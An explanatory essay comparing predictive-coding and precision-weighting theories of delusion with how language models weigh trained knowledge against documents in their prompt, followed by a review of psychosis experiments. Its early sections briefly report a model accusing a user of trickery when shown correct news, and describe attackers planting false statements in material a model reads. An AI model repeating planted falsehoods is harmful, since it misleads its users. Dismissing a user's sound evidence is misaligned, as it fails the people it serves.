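# Precision weighting theories of delusion and the conflict between what a language model knows and what it reads

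## What is being compared?

Precision weighting is an idea from computational psychiatry, which describes mental illness using mathematical models of how the brain processes information. According to the theory, the brain combines its expectations with information from the senses, weighting each by its estimated reliability, and delusions come from errors in those weights. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also combine two sources. They learn facts in training, and the prompt often includes further text, such as a web page, that may contradict those facts. Some models stick to an outdated answer even when the prompt contains the correction, and some repeat a falsehood from the prompt even though they answer correctly without it. The question is whether a theory developed for patients also explains these two errors.

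### One question and one document

A language model whose training data end in early 2026 will have learned that Argentina holds the men's football World Cup. That was correct until July 2026, when Spain beat Argentina in the final, according to Euronews' *Spain win second World Cup with victory over Argentina* (2026). If the prompt contains a report of the final and the model still answers "Argentina" when asked who holds the title, it has ignored a correct document.

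Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use this case to explain why people usually want a model to follow the text in its prompt over what it learned in training. Their experiments show the opposite danger, that a model may repeat a false statement from its prompt. A model that can name Warsaw unaided may answer "London" when the prompt opens with "The capital of Poland is London". Attackers can exploit this by planting false statements in material that a model will read.

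Both errors also occur outside the laboratory. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* reports that the model kept answering that the year was 2024, where its training data ended, and that its replies accused Karpathy of a trick even after he supplied news articles and search screenshots. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which ChatGPT and Gemini used a journalist's fabricated blog post as a source and repeated its claims as fact. The blog case fits the comparison less well, because the models probably had no stored answer that the post contradicted.

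Whether "London" counts as an error also depends on the request. The two failures exist only when the user wants to know what is true. Someone who asks what a document claims wants the document's answer, true or not. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that names the wrong director for a film. The wrong name is the right reply if the model is told to answer from the document, but a mistake if it is told to answer from its own knowledge.

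### The terms

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines parametric knowledge as the knowledge a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. In practice, it is what the model can use to answer a question without any document. Context is the text the model receives along with the question, including earlier turns of a conversation. Much of it comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Developers use this technique because retraining a model whenever a fact changes would cost too much.

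In a knowledge conflict, the context and the model's parametric knowledge support different answers. If the model gives the answer that the context supports, it shows context-following. Researchers sometimes also use "knowledge conflict" for documents that contradict each other, or for a model whose own answers vary with the wording of the question, but the comparison with delusions concerns conflicts between parametric knowledge and context.

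The definition requires that the model had an answer to begin with, so experimenters have to check this. Fouilhé and colleagues asked their questions once without any misleading statement and found that several smaller models could not name the author of any book in the set. Those models had almost never resisted a false author because they had no answer of their own, although this looked like trust in the context.

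The clinical meaning of "delusion" is narrower than the everyday one. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, as quoted in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026), describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* gives a longer definition from the same manual, which adds that the belief is false, rests on incorrect inference about the outside world, and is not ordinarily shared by other members of the person's culture. A hallucination, by contrast, is a perception without a stimulus to cause it. In AI, "hallucination" has come to mean any fluent falsehood in a model's output, which matches neither clinical term. The subject here is the answers that models give, not the delusions that some people may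 develop while using chatbots.

The manual's short definition resembles only one of the two failures, answering "Argentina" with the match report in the prompt. A model that does this has, loosely speaking, a belief that did not change in light of conflicting evidence, whereas a model that answers "London" has changed its answer too easily. The psychiatric theory could apply to both failures because it concerns the balance between prior beliefs and new signals, which can fail in either direction. In its best-known form, the theory attributes the beginnings of delusion to too much weight on incoming signals and too little on prior beliefs, so on that version the "London" failure would be more like a forming delusion.

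### Two equations

A prior is the belief held before the new evidence arrives. The simplest case has a single unknown quantity, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior over its value, and one noisy observation. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so a narrow curve has high precision and a wide one low precision. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* gives the exact result of Bayes' rule for this case:

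new mean = old mean + [π_obs / (π_prior + π_obs)] × (observation − old mean)

new precision = π_prior + π_obs

Here π_prior is the precision of the prior and π_obs is the precision of the observation. The last bracketed term in the first line is the prediction error, the difference between what was expected and what was observed. The fraction in front of it determines how far the belief moves toward the observation.

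Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with precision 4, and a thermometer with precision 1 reads 25. The thermometer has 1/5 of the total precision, so the estimate moves 1/5 of the way towards the reading, to 21. If the person wrongly takes the thermometer to be as precise as the expectation, the fraction becomes 1/2 and the estimate moves to 22.5, although neither the expectation nor the reading has changed. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) places this kind of misjudged precision at the centre of its explanation of psychosis.

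Warsaw and London leave no room for a compromise halfway, so knowledge conflicts need a second equation. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it (or, with several answers in play, of one answer's probability divided by a rival's). Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write the change from reading a document as a sum:

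log-odds of B over A, after reading = log-odds of B over A, before reading + shift due to the document

That much is bookkeeping, and it holds for any system that assigns probabilities to answers. It becomes a theory once someone specifies the shift. For an ideal reasoner who faces a document that is right with probability r, and whose errors fall evenly on all the wrong answers, Kawada and Kellis derive

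shift = log[r / (1 − r)] + log(number of possible wrong answers)

With only two possible answers there is one wrong one, and the last term is zero.

Suppose a model is 95% sure of A, and a document that is right 80% of the time says B. The document would say B with probability 0.8 if B were true, and with probability 0.2 if A were true. The odds of A against B are therefore 0.95 × 0.2 to 0.05 × 0.8, or 19 to 4, which gives A a probability of about 83%. In natural logarithms, the odds of B start at −2.94, the document adds 1.39, and the total of −1.56 still favours A. If the document is right 99% of the time, it adds 4.60 instead, which makes the total positive and gives B a probability of about 84%. A and B are equally likely when the document's reliability equals the model's initial confidence of 95%.

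A reasoner who does this sum perfectly can still make both of the errors described above. With the 80% document, the best answer is A, but in about 17% of such cases the document was right and the reasoner ignored it. With the 99% document, the best answer is B, but in about 16% of such cases the reasoner has repeated a falsehood. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model gave the document the wrong weight. To show that, an experimenter has to know how confident the model was beforehand and how reliable the document was, and then find that the model's answers differ from the ones this sum gives. The model's confidence must also be calibrated, meaning that claims it holds with 95% confidence are true about 95% of the time.

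Most questions have more than two possible answers, which makes a document stronger evidence than the two-answer case suggests. Suppose a question has a hundred wrong answers, and a document is wrong 20% of the time, with its errors spread evenly among them. It will then give any particular wrong answer only 0.2% of the time. If the document gives B as the answer, the likelihood ratio in favour of B is 400, compared with 4 when there are only two possible answers.

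| Document is right | Possible wrong answers | Belief in B before reading | Leading answer after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 5% | A, about 83% |
| 99% | 1 | 5% | B, about 84% |
| 80% | 100 | 5% | B, about 95% |
| 80% | 100 | 0.05% | A, about 79% |

The gain in the third row assumes that B was the model's only serious alternative and held all of the remaining 5%. In the last row, the model spreads that 5% evenly over a hundred wrong answers, so B starts a hundred times lower, which cancels the gain in the comparison between A and B. The assumption that documents' errors are evenly spread also matters. Many people who misremember the capital of Australia say Sydney, so a document that gives Sydney as the answer is much weaker evidence than one that gives a town nobody would name by mistake.

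The two equations are similar, but they differ in a way that limits how literally the psychiatric theory can be applied to language models. In the Gaussian case, the prior has a mean and a separate precision, and an observation always raises the precision, even when it contradicts the expectation. In the two-answer case, a single number, 95%, represents both what the model believes and how firmly, and contrary evidence can lower that confidence. So "too much precision on the prior" has no automatic equivalent in the two-answer case. Kawada and Kellis supply one by multiplying the prior log-odds by a weight. An ideal reasoner has a weight of one, and a weight below one means that the earlier belief counts for less than it should. Reliability, through log[r / (1 − r)], has the same role as the precision of the observation in the Gaussian equation.

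### Three things called a prior

A claim that a model has a "strong prior" may mean any of three things, and an experiment that measures one of them may provide little evidence about the others.

The word "prior" can mean belief in a particular fact, such as the 95% for A. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) uses it in roughly this way. In that study, language models predicted numbers from a handful of examples, some of which the researchers replaced with ones that contradicted what the variable names implied. Predictions shifted more slowly when the names were meaningful than when they were anonymous. In four of the five models, the stored knowledge behaved like a prior that the examples updated.

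It can also mean the context prior, which is the share of contexts that a model treats as reliable before it has examined the one at hand. The context prior supplies the value of r when nothing in the prompt shows whether the document's source is reliable. A model can be very sure that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and still answer "London" if its context prior is high enough.

The third meaning is how common a string of words is in text generally. "London", for example, is common in English. Yu and colleagues, whose 2023 experiments Fouilhé and colleagues repeated on 31 models, found that a more common false city made the remembered capital more likely to win, whereas a simple preference for frequent words would have favoured the false city. The frequency of the country's name relates to the first meaning instead, because a model trained on more text about Poland has probably stored its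 capital more firmly.

### Earlier proposals

Several authors have connected language models, mostly in general terms, with predictive processing, the family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, describe language models as atypical cases of active inference, a theory on which living things reduce prediction error by revising their beliefs and by acting on the world. They expect fluent falsehoods from a system that learns from text without its context, where a line about heretics and swords may come from a chronicle or a video game. They also compare a model, whose output becomes part of its own input, to a patient with a delusion of control, who cannot tell their own actions from outside influence.

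Their analogy, however, compares perception to training. In a knowledge conflict, the new evidence arrives in the prompt, after training has ended, and reading it does not alter the weights. The prediction errors that shaped the model therefore differ from the discrepancy between its stored answer and a document. The same caution applies to *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025), which notes that neuroscience and AI arrived separately at learning by prediction, but finds that language models lack action, compositional structure and episodic memory of the kind found in current brain models.

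Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, compares false perceptions in people with false statements by models, and mentions misweighted priors as a cause of the false perceptions. The paper is a literature review and classification, and contains no experiment. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, borrowed another psychiatric term, confabulation, which means filling gaps in memory with inventions without intending to deceive.

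*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* comes closest to the present comparison and explicitly names aberrant precision weighting. Its example is Whisper, a program that turns speech into text. When the audio is poor, regularities learned in training override the audio, and Whisper produces words that nobody spoke. But the article concedes that Whisper does not implement Bayesian inference, and degraded audio differs from a clear document that contradicts a known fact. The analogy with Whisper therefore cannot show whether models misweight documents in the way the theory proposes for patients.

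### Four tests

The comparison could succeed to different degrees. At the least, it should describe how models behave. If it does, models will keep their answers more often when they were confident beforehand, and defer to a source more often when it is good. This is a weak test, since nearly any sensible account of belief predicts the same.

It could also fit quantitatively. We can use the log-odds sum to calculate how far a given document should move a given belief, and a precision fault should appear as a stable departure from that amount. If the departure changes whenever someone rewords the question, a single misplaced weight describes it poorly. A good fit would be useful even if the network calculates nothing like Bayes' rule. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Bayesian models in general can help explain a system that only roughly approximates them.

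The theory has biological candidates for the mechanism in patients, chiefly dopamine and a class of glutamate receptor, which Sterzer and colleagues connect with the precision of signals and of priors. To identify a mechanism in a language model, researchers would have to find components inside the network that carry an estimate of reliability, and show that changing them changes how much the model relies on the document.

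The last test is whether the theory leads to better fixes than engineers would have found without it. If errors arise because a model misjudges how reliable its sources are, then giving it accurate information about a source's track record should reduce both kinds of error. A general instruction to trust documents more would reduce one kind but increase the other.

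## How is precision weighting thought to produce delusions?

In the thermometer example, an estimate moved too far because someone thought the thermometer was more precise than it was. The best-known computational account of delusions starts from a similar mistake. Fletcher and Frith set out an influential version in 2009. Adams, Stephan and colleagues built simulations on the same idea in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (2013), and Sterzer and colleagues later called it the canonical account. It explains fairly well how a delusion could begin, but much less well why it lasts.

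### From a wrong weight to a false belief

The account belongs to predictive coding, a theory that treats the brain as a hierarchy. Higher levels hold general beliefs, such as that a neighbour is friendly, and send predictions to lower levels that handle sights and sounds. Any mismatch travels back up as a prediction error. The error is weighted by its precision, or reliability, and can revise the higher-level beliefs. Parrott (2019), in *Delusional predictions and explanations*, points out that the brain cannot know how reliable its signals are, so it has to estimate their precision too.

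On this account, the precision estimates are wrong in psychosis. Priors get too little precision, incoming signals get too much, or both. Adams and colleagues compare this error to a badly run t-test. A t-test divides the gap between data and expectation by the standard error. If the gap is 2 and the standard error is 2, t is 1, which is not significant. A researcher who wrongly puts the standard error at 0.5 gets a t of 4 from the same data and reports an effect that the data don't support.

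For the patient, the equivalent of that false discovery is an ordinary event that seems important. A stranger coughs, or the same car passes twice, and the error signal is too strong to ignore. In the resulting state, which psychiatrists call delusional mood, the world feels strange and changed, and the person notices coincidences that others would dismiss. These experiences seem to need an explanation, and a delusion provides one. If strangers were following the person, the coughs and passing cars would be expected, so believing this reduces the errors.

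Adams and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose temperature warning light is so sensitive that it flashes at the slightest fluctuation. The driver takes the car to a garage, where the mechanics find nothing wrong, but the light keeps flashing. The driver begins to doubt the mechanics, and then the guide that recommended them. The driver's only mistake is believing that the light is reliable. Given that belief, each step is reasonable, though it looks slightly paranoid to anyone who hasn't seen the light. Likewise, a patient may form predictions and register errors normally, and go wrong only in how much weight the errors are given.

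Sterzer and colleagues suggest that the weak priors come from underactive NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate, and the overly precise signals from excess dopamine. Ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, can induce a delusional mood.

Before predictive coding was applied to delusions, Brendan Maher argued in 1974 that a delusion is a hypothesis that a person reaches by normal reasoning to explain unusual perceptions. Heinz and Kapur later proposed that excess dopamine makes ordinary events seem significant. Predictive coding theories also treat delusions as explanations of experience, but Parrott notes that their supporters tend to think the experience need not be conscious. They also doubt that perception and reasoning are separate processes. Sterzer and colleagues see the theory's main advantage as its numerical parameters, which researchers can estimate for each patient and compare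 with symptoms.

### The paradox of fixed beliefs

Weak priors should make beliefs easy to change, including the delusion itself, which becomes the prior for interpreting later events once a person adopts it. Someone who decides on Monday that the neighbours are spying because of one odd glance should give up the idea on Tuesday after one friendly wave. A belief that changed so easily would not meet the psychiatric definition of a delusion.

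In *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* (2016), Corlett, Honey and Fletcher accepted that because their 2007 model explained how people update beliefs too readily, it was "inherently failing to explain" why the new beliefs hold firm. *The paradox of delusions* finds the same split across psychology and neuroscience, where some researchers describe delusions as unmoved by evidence and others as formed on too little evidence.

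According to Sterzer and colleagues, delusions are often still malleable in early psychosis and become fixed in chronic patients. So a repair to the theory could let the precision weights change over time, or differ between parts of the hierarchy.

### Strong convictions above weak perceptions

Sterzer and colleagues suggest that weak low-level priors leave perception uncertain, and that the brain compensates by relying more heavily on abstract, high-level beliefs. In the 2013 simulations, Adams and colleagues could offset overweighted prediction errors by raising the precision of high-level beliefs, but this made the system less responsive to sensory input.

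A strong belief of this kind can change how a person perceives evidence before they weigh it. A patient who is certain that a neighbour is hostile may see a threat in a neutral face, so the face doesn't count against the belief. Beliefs about other people would be especially vulnerable to this effect, since nobody can fully know what someone else intends. Arguing with the patient may backfire if the patient has come to regard other people as unreliable.

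Lincoln and colleagues, who reviewed 74 models of why delusions persist, are not satisfied with the precision weighting account. They ask why the weighting should fail at some levels and fail in the opposite direction at others, and why such a general fault does not distort many more of a patient's beliefs. They also raise the case of Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Some of these patients briefly realise that the belief is false, but the correction does not last. If the high-level belief were shaping their perception, that person should seem familiar again once they realise this, and the correction should last.

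### Beliefs that harden

*Models of persecutory delusions* (Diaconescu, Hauke and Borgwardt, 2019) divides the illness by time instead. In the formation phase, the patient's model of the world is uncertain. In the consolidation phase, the delusion has too much precision and dampens the stray signals that led to it. This fits the clinical course, but we still need to know how a patient gets from the first phase to the second.

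Corlett and colleagues suggest one route, based on memory research. A reminder can make a stored memory briefly changeable before the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. Stray prediction errors might keep reminding a patient of the delusion without contradicting it, strengthening it each time. Lincoln and colleagues object that researchers still do not know when a reminder will have this effect, and that reconsolidation may sometimes help to extinguish a fear.

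Ashinoff, Singletary, Baker and Horga propose that overweighted high-level priors produce a primacy bias, in which early interpretations dominate later evidence. An ideal reasoner adds up independent evidence in log-odds, so +1 and −1 cancel out in either order. A primacy bias could arise if a reasoner multiplied the log-odds of the existing belief by 1.5 before adding each new piece of evidence. Starting from even odds, +1 followed by −1 would then leave 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, or about 62% confidence in the claim, while the reverse order would leave 38%. A further piece of evidence that favours neither side would raise the 62% to 68%.

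Such a bias would explain fixed beliefs, but it should also have protected the patient's earlier belief that the neighbours were harmless, which the patient had presumably held for years before falling ill. The proposal therefore still needs something to loosen the old beliefs before the delusion takes hold.

### A fast guess that goes uncorrected

Delusions can also arrive suddenly and fully formed, with a feeling of revelation. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* (Harding, Wolpe and colleagues, 2024) argues that gradual error correction shouldn't produce such delusions. To explain them, it uses hybrid predictive coding, which adds a second process called amortised inference. This is a learned shortcut from an input to a first guess, based on the conclusions slower inference reached in similar cases. Gradual error correction then refines the guess.

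Most people asked to solve 2*x* = 20 answer 10 at once. Zero is also correct if *x* stands for the missing second digit, but it looks like a mistake. People don't notice that they have assumed the problem is algebra, and this assumption makes the other answer hard to see.

Harding and colleagues' main example is a bread knife. When a drawer opens in a horror film and reveals one, the viewer just knows that it will be used for something sinister. In a friend's kitchen, the same person would expect it to be used for cutting bread. A delusion might begin when the brain makes the horror-film guess in the friend's kitchen. Normally the slow process would correct the guess using the prior knowledge that friends' knives are harmless. If that prior has become too uncertain, as in the canonical account, the guess goes uncorrected, even if the fast process that produced it is not faulty.

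This could also explain why a delusion feels more like a perception than a conclusion. Similarly, people who come home to a smashed front door and scattered belongings don't feel that they are inferring a burglary, even though they didn't see it happen.

Delusions are thought to become fixed through a feedback loop. Slow inference reduces error step by step, so it can stop at an explanation that fits better than similar ones but isn't the best overall. Suppose a colleague smiles after a speaker makes a mistake in a presentation. "Gloating" fits the smile about as well as "friendly support", so once the speaker settles on "gloating", further checking may never change that conclusion. The fast process then learns from it and starts closer to "gloating" next time. After days or weeks, the speaker could be stuck with the belief even though the slow process is working normally.

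Harding and colleagues offered this as a preliminary idea, without a working model. Bednaričová's master's thesis, *Modeling Delusions Through Hybrid Predictive Coding* (2026), tested part of it in a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, each paired with one of two context signals. During training, the digit 3 appeared mostly in the second context. When the trained network received 3s in the first context, its fast guess assigned about 42% of them to the second context. A hundred steps of slow inference, which should have corrected these errors, increased the share to about 60%, and almost none of the 3s ended up with the right label. When slow inference started from small random values instead, the same network got about 87% right, which shows that the bad starting point caused the errors. The mechanism can therefore work in a simple system, but the experiment doesn't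 show whether it operates in patients.

*Everything is connected* (Adams, Vincent and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar trap that forms through habit. Simulated agents chose between two cards with help from an advisor who might be untrustworthy. An agent that often distrusted the advisor developed a habit of distrust, which then influenced what it inferred about the advisor. The researchers counted an agent as delusional if its false beliefs were frequent, confident and rarely corrected. When the advisor's trustworthiness changed and the agents had moods, 3.2% of 972 agents met these criteria. None did when the advisor was consistently trustworthy and the agents had no moods. No single parameter was both necessary and sufficient for delusion. A simulated antipsychotic drug, which reduced the agents' confidence in their own actions, lowered the rate from 3.2% to 0.5%.

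### Why hallucinations get the opposite explanation

Researchers often attribute hallucinations to priors that are too precise and delusions to priors that are too imprecise, a division that *Modelling mood updating* states. The symptoms suggest this division. Someone who hears a voice in a silent room has no outside sound to overweight, so the voice has to come from expectation. A delusion often starts when someone gives too much meaning to something that did happen, such as a glance.

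Weak priors can explain voices too, so the division is not strict. The brain normally predicts the results of a person's own actions, including inner speech, and turns down its response to them. If that prediction is too weak, a person's inner speech may seem to come from someone else. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that a strong expectation of speech turns noise in the hearing system into a voice, and that a weak prediction of one's own actions makes the voice seem like someone else's. They acknowledge that this requires strong and weak priors in the same brain at the same time.

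### Is a wrong weight enough?

Two-factor theory, which Max Coltheart and colleagues developed, holds that a delusion needs two faults. In Capgras delusion, the first fault disconnects face recognition from the autonomic nervous system, which produces bodily responses such as a quickened pulse. The patient recognises the spouse's face but lacks the usual bodily response to it, which would make sense if the spouse were an impostor. The second fault, which the theory links to damage in the right frontal cortex, stops the patient from revising the impostor idea in light of new evidence.

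A second fault would directly explain why delusions are so fixed, which the canonical account explains least well. Corlett and Fletcher's *Modelling delusions as temporally-evolving beliefs* discusses a newer version of this idea, in which the second fault is a bias against disconfirming evidence. But Lincoln and colleagues find even the correlations between this bias and the persistence of delusions unconvincing.

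Sterzer and colleagues reply that imprecise priors alone might both distort perception and leave the person freer to accept bizarre explanations. Parrott sees no need to choose, since a predictive model can contain two faults.

Parrott's own objection to both theories is that precision determines how strongly an error pushes a person to revise their beliefs, but not which new beliefs the person considers. An impostor is a very poor explanation for a missing feeling of familiarity. Illness or tiredness would be much better, and most people would never think of an impostor at all. Precision weighting may explain why a patient abandons the old belief, but the theories still have to explain where such an implausible replacement comes from.

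Harding and colleagues offer a partial answer. They propose that personal history determines which fast guesses are available to a person, so someone with a history of trauma may have more threatening ones. This could explain a suspicion that a friend means harm, but it is less clear how anyone's past would supply the idea that their spouse has been replaced.

### A theory that could fit anything

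Supporters of predictive coding have offered opposite explanations of the same symptom. Parrott contrasts Philip Corlett, who attributes it to overly precise error signals, with Jakob Hohwy, who suggests overreliance on prior expectations. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, a review from January 2026, describes schizophrenia as too much weight on priors, the reverse of the canonical account. The two sets of simulations above also differ. In the 2013 simulations, the fault was too much sensory precision relative to priors, while in the 2022 simulations, delusions became more likely as the agents trusted the feedback on their choices less.

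If priors can be weak or strong at any level and at any stage of the illness, some combination will fit almost any result. The theory can attribute weak priors to a patient who changes their mind too quickly, strong priors to one who never does, and weak priors at one level but strong priors at another to one who does both. Harding and colleagues, who work within the framework, warn that such add-on explanations show how poorly specified it is. Used this loosely, the theory would explain neither a language model that answers "Argentina" nor one that answers "London", because it would fit both equally well.

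Parrott does not count the disagreement against predictive coding, because a general theory of the brain need not trace every delusion to the same fault. Sterzer and colleagues reply similarly. They agree that a theory that explains everything is of little use, but they claim that a fault in a given component should have characteristic effects, even though different faults may produce overlapping symptoms. For example, researchers could test whether delusions go with weak low-level priors and hallucinations with strong high-level ones, and could study both symptoms in the same patients.

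This reply is sound only if researchers commit to a level and a direction before they see the results. For example, Harding and colleagues predict that disrupting the signals that travel down the hierarchy should leave people's performance unchanged in settings where they have already learned a shortcut, and worsen it in new ones.

Researchers have also tested the hierarchical version, with mixed results. *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* (2020) found weaker perceptual priors in people at risk of psychosis than in patients with a first episode, and stronger cognitive priors in those patients than in healthy people. *No common factor for illusory percepts* (2023) found no link between a tendency towards delusions and either weak sensory priors or strong cognitive priors.

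## How well does the theory fit people with psychosis?

Because the theory allows priors to be weak or strong at any level, only experiments that measure the weights can test it. The most common experiment in this field, a guessing game with coloured beads, shows that many people with delusions decide quickly, but it doesn't measure the weights or explain the quick decisions.

### Two beads are often enough

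In the beads task, the experimenter shows the participant two jars, one with 85 black beads and 15 red, the other with 15 black and 85 red. The experimenter then chooses a jar out of sight and draws beads from it one at a time until the participant is ready to say which jar it is. People with delusions tend to ask for fewer beads than other people. *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis* gives the usual criterion for "jumping to conclusions" as a decision after two beads or fewer.

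The jumping to conclusions bias seems to support the canonical account, in which new evidence gets too much weight. *Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) pooled many studies of it and found that, among people with psychosis, the bias was linked to about 1.5 times the odds of having delusions. Its correlation with the severity of delusions was very weak (−0.09) and may not exist. Other reviews disagree about what the bias is associated with. *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (2017) ties it to delusions specifically, while *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025) concluded that either the bias is unrelated to delusional ideas or one of the two is poorly measured.

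The number of beads a person draws before deciding is an imperfect measure of jumping to conclusions. Each black bead multiplies the odds of the mainly black jar by 85/15, so two in a row make that jar about 97% likely. Stopping there is hardly reckless, and *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* makes the same point in discussing healthy people, who usually ask for more beads. The number also depends on how sure a person wants to be and how eager they are to finish. *Taking others into account* (2021) warns that poor performance on such tasks can reflect poor comprehension of the task rather than poor inference. Patients and controls may also have taken the test under different conditions. According to *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making*, only 3 of the 35 studies in one meta-analysis clearly reported the test conditions,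 and 13 gave no information about them.

### The Fisher task

A better experiment would vary the prior and the evidence separately and ask participants for a degree of confidence instead of a decision. Jardri, Duverne and colleagues did this in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* (2017), testing 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy controls of similar age, gender and education.

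Participants judged which of two lakes a red fish came from. They first saw two baskets for one second, and the baskets' relative sizes showed how much the fisher preferred each lake. This preference was the prior. Two lakes then replaced the baskets, each with 50 fish, some red and some black. The proportions were mirrored, so if 80% of the fish in the right lake were red, 20% were red in the left. These proportions were the evidence, and they stayed on the screen. Participants answered by clicking on a scale from certainty about the left lake to certainty about the right. Each person did this 240 times with different baskets and fish.

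The researchers compared three models of the answers. The simplest is Bayes' rule in log-odds:

L_c = L_p + L_s

Here L_p is the log-odds of the right lake based on the baskets, L_s is the log-odds based on the fish, and L_c is the log-odds of the participant's answer. If the right basket is four times as large as the left, L_p is 1.39. If 40% of the fish are red on the right and 60% on the left, L_s is −0.41. The sum is 0.98, so an ideal participant would be about 73% confident in the right lake.

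The weighted Bayes model lets a person trust either source less than fully. The formulas appear most legibly in a later study with the same task, by Angeletos Chrysaitis, Jardri and colleagues (2021), in *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits*:

L_c = F(L_p, w_p) + F(L_s, w_s)

F(L, w) = ln { [w·e^L + 1 − w] / [(1 − w)·e^L + w] }

The weight w runs from 0.5, where the source has no influence, to 1, where the person trusts it completely and F(L, w) equals L. Between those values, F limits a source's contribution to ln[w / (1 − w)], however extreme the baskets or the fish. With two possible answers, this limit equals the ideal shift for a document of reliability w. F also shrinks weak signals. With w at 0.8, a small imbalance in the fish counts for only about 60% of its proper value, and no setting of w can raise that above 100%.

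The circular inference model removes that limit by letting the same information count more than once:

L_c = F(L_p + I, w_p) + F(L_s + I, w_s)

I = F(a_p·L_p, w_p) + F(a_s·L_s, w_s)

The extra term I represents an echo of the evidence. A few more red fish on the right lead the brain to expect the right lake, and it then treats that expectation as new evidence for that lake. Jardri and colleagues attribute this to the brain's two-way excitatory connections, which produce echoes that inhibition would normally cancel. The parameters a_s and a_p set how strongly the evidence from the fish and the baskets, respectively, echoes. When both are zero, the model reduces to weighted Bayes.

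The effect is easiest to see when w_p and w_s are both 1, because the formula then reduces to

L_c = (1 + 2a_p)·L_p + (1 + 2a_s)·L_s

Suppose the baskets are equal and 60% of the fish on the right are red. The correct confidence in the right lake is 60%. With a_s at 1, the evidence from the fish counts three times and confidence rises to 77%. With a_s at 2, it counts five times and confidence rises to 88%. This is like hearing a rumour from five friends and taking it as strong confirmation, when all five heard it from the same person.

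Jardri and colleagues scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for extra parameters. A lower score is better.

| Model | Free parameters per person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 0 | 8,464 |
| Weighted Bayes | 2 | 5,293 |
| Circular inference | 4 | 1,220 |

Weighted Bayes failed because a slight change in the fish moved people's confidence by more than its full value as evidence when the odds were near even. The fish also had more effect when the baskets were nearly equal, but weighted Bayes predicts the same effect regardless of the baskets.

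### What differed in the patients

The patients gave the baskets less weight than the controls did, as the canonical account predicts. They gave the fish only slightly more weight, and the groups differed far more clearly in a_s, the over-counting of the fish. The patients over-counted the baskets about as much as the controls did. Among the patients, a_s correlated with the severity of delusions (0.61) and of hallucinations (0.47), but these figures are rough because there were so few patients.

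This supports the canonical account only in part. Jardri and colleagues point out that trusting the fish too much can't explain the patients' answers, because even complete trust gives the fish no more than their full value. That argument holds if "weight" means a judgement of reliability, which has a natural maximum that the patients exceeded. But if weight is just a number that multiplies the log-odds, it can be 3 or 5, and is then hard to distinguish from over-counting. Many writers on precision don't separate these meanings. In the thermometer example, where the quantity is continuous, over-counting a reading and overestimating its precision could produce the same estimate.

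The patients may have given the baskets less weight because of their poorer working memory. The baskets had vanished by the time people answered, and across all 50 participants, those with poorer working memory gave them less weight. Some trials also went against the idea of a weak prior. When every red fish was in one lake, the baskets no longer mattered and the controls ignored them, but the patients' answers still shifted with the baskets.

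*Taking others into account* tested 35 patients and 40 controls with a social version of the beads task, and its results also favoured the circular model, with more over-counting of evidence in patients. But Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues give reasons for caution. They ran the Fisher task online and found over-counting in people without any diagnosis, and no more of it in people with autism. They also generated artificial answers from known parameter values and checked whether the fitting procedure could recover those values. It recovered the weights very well (correlations above 0.9) but the over-counting parameters only moderately (0.54 to 0.71). Their version had 130 trials instead of 240, which may have made recovery worse. The lakes also always come after the baskets, so a habit of favouring whatever came last would look the same as over-counting the fish.

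### Do the two signals belong together?

All three models assume that the baskets and the fish are about the same thing. Outside the laboratory, people often have to work this out. A voice and a pair of moving lips may belong to one speaker or to two, and it makes sense to combine them only if they belong to one. Researchers call this problem causal inference. The standard solution is to make one estimate for each possibility and average them:

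estimate = P(same source) × combined estimate + P(different sources) × separate estimate

Suppose someone sees one flash, hears two beeps, and has to say how many flashes there were. If hearing is four times as precise as sight, the combined estimate is 1.8. If the flash and beeps are 75% likely to share a source, the final estimate is 1.6, and the person may well report two flashes. With four beeps, the combined estimate is 3.4, but a shared source is much less likely. If that probability is 10%, the final estimate is 1.24. Four beeps therefore change the estimate less than two do, which precision weighting alone would not produce.

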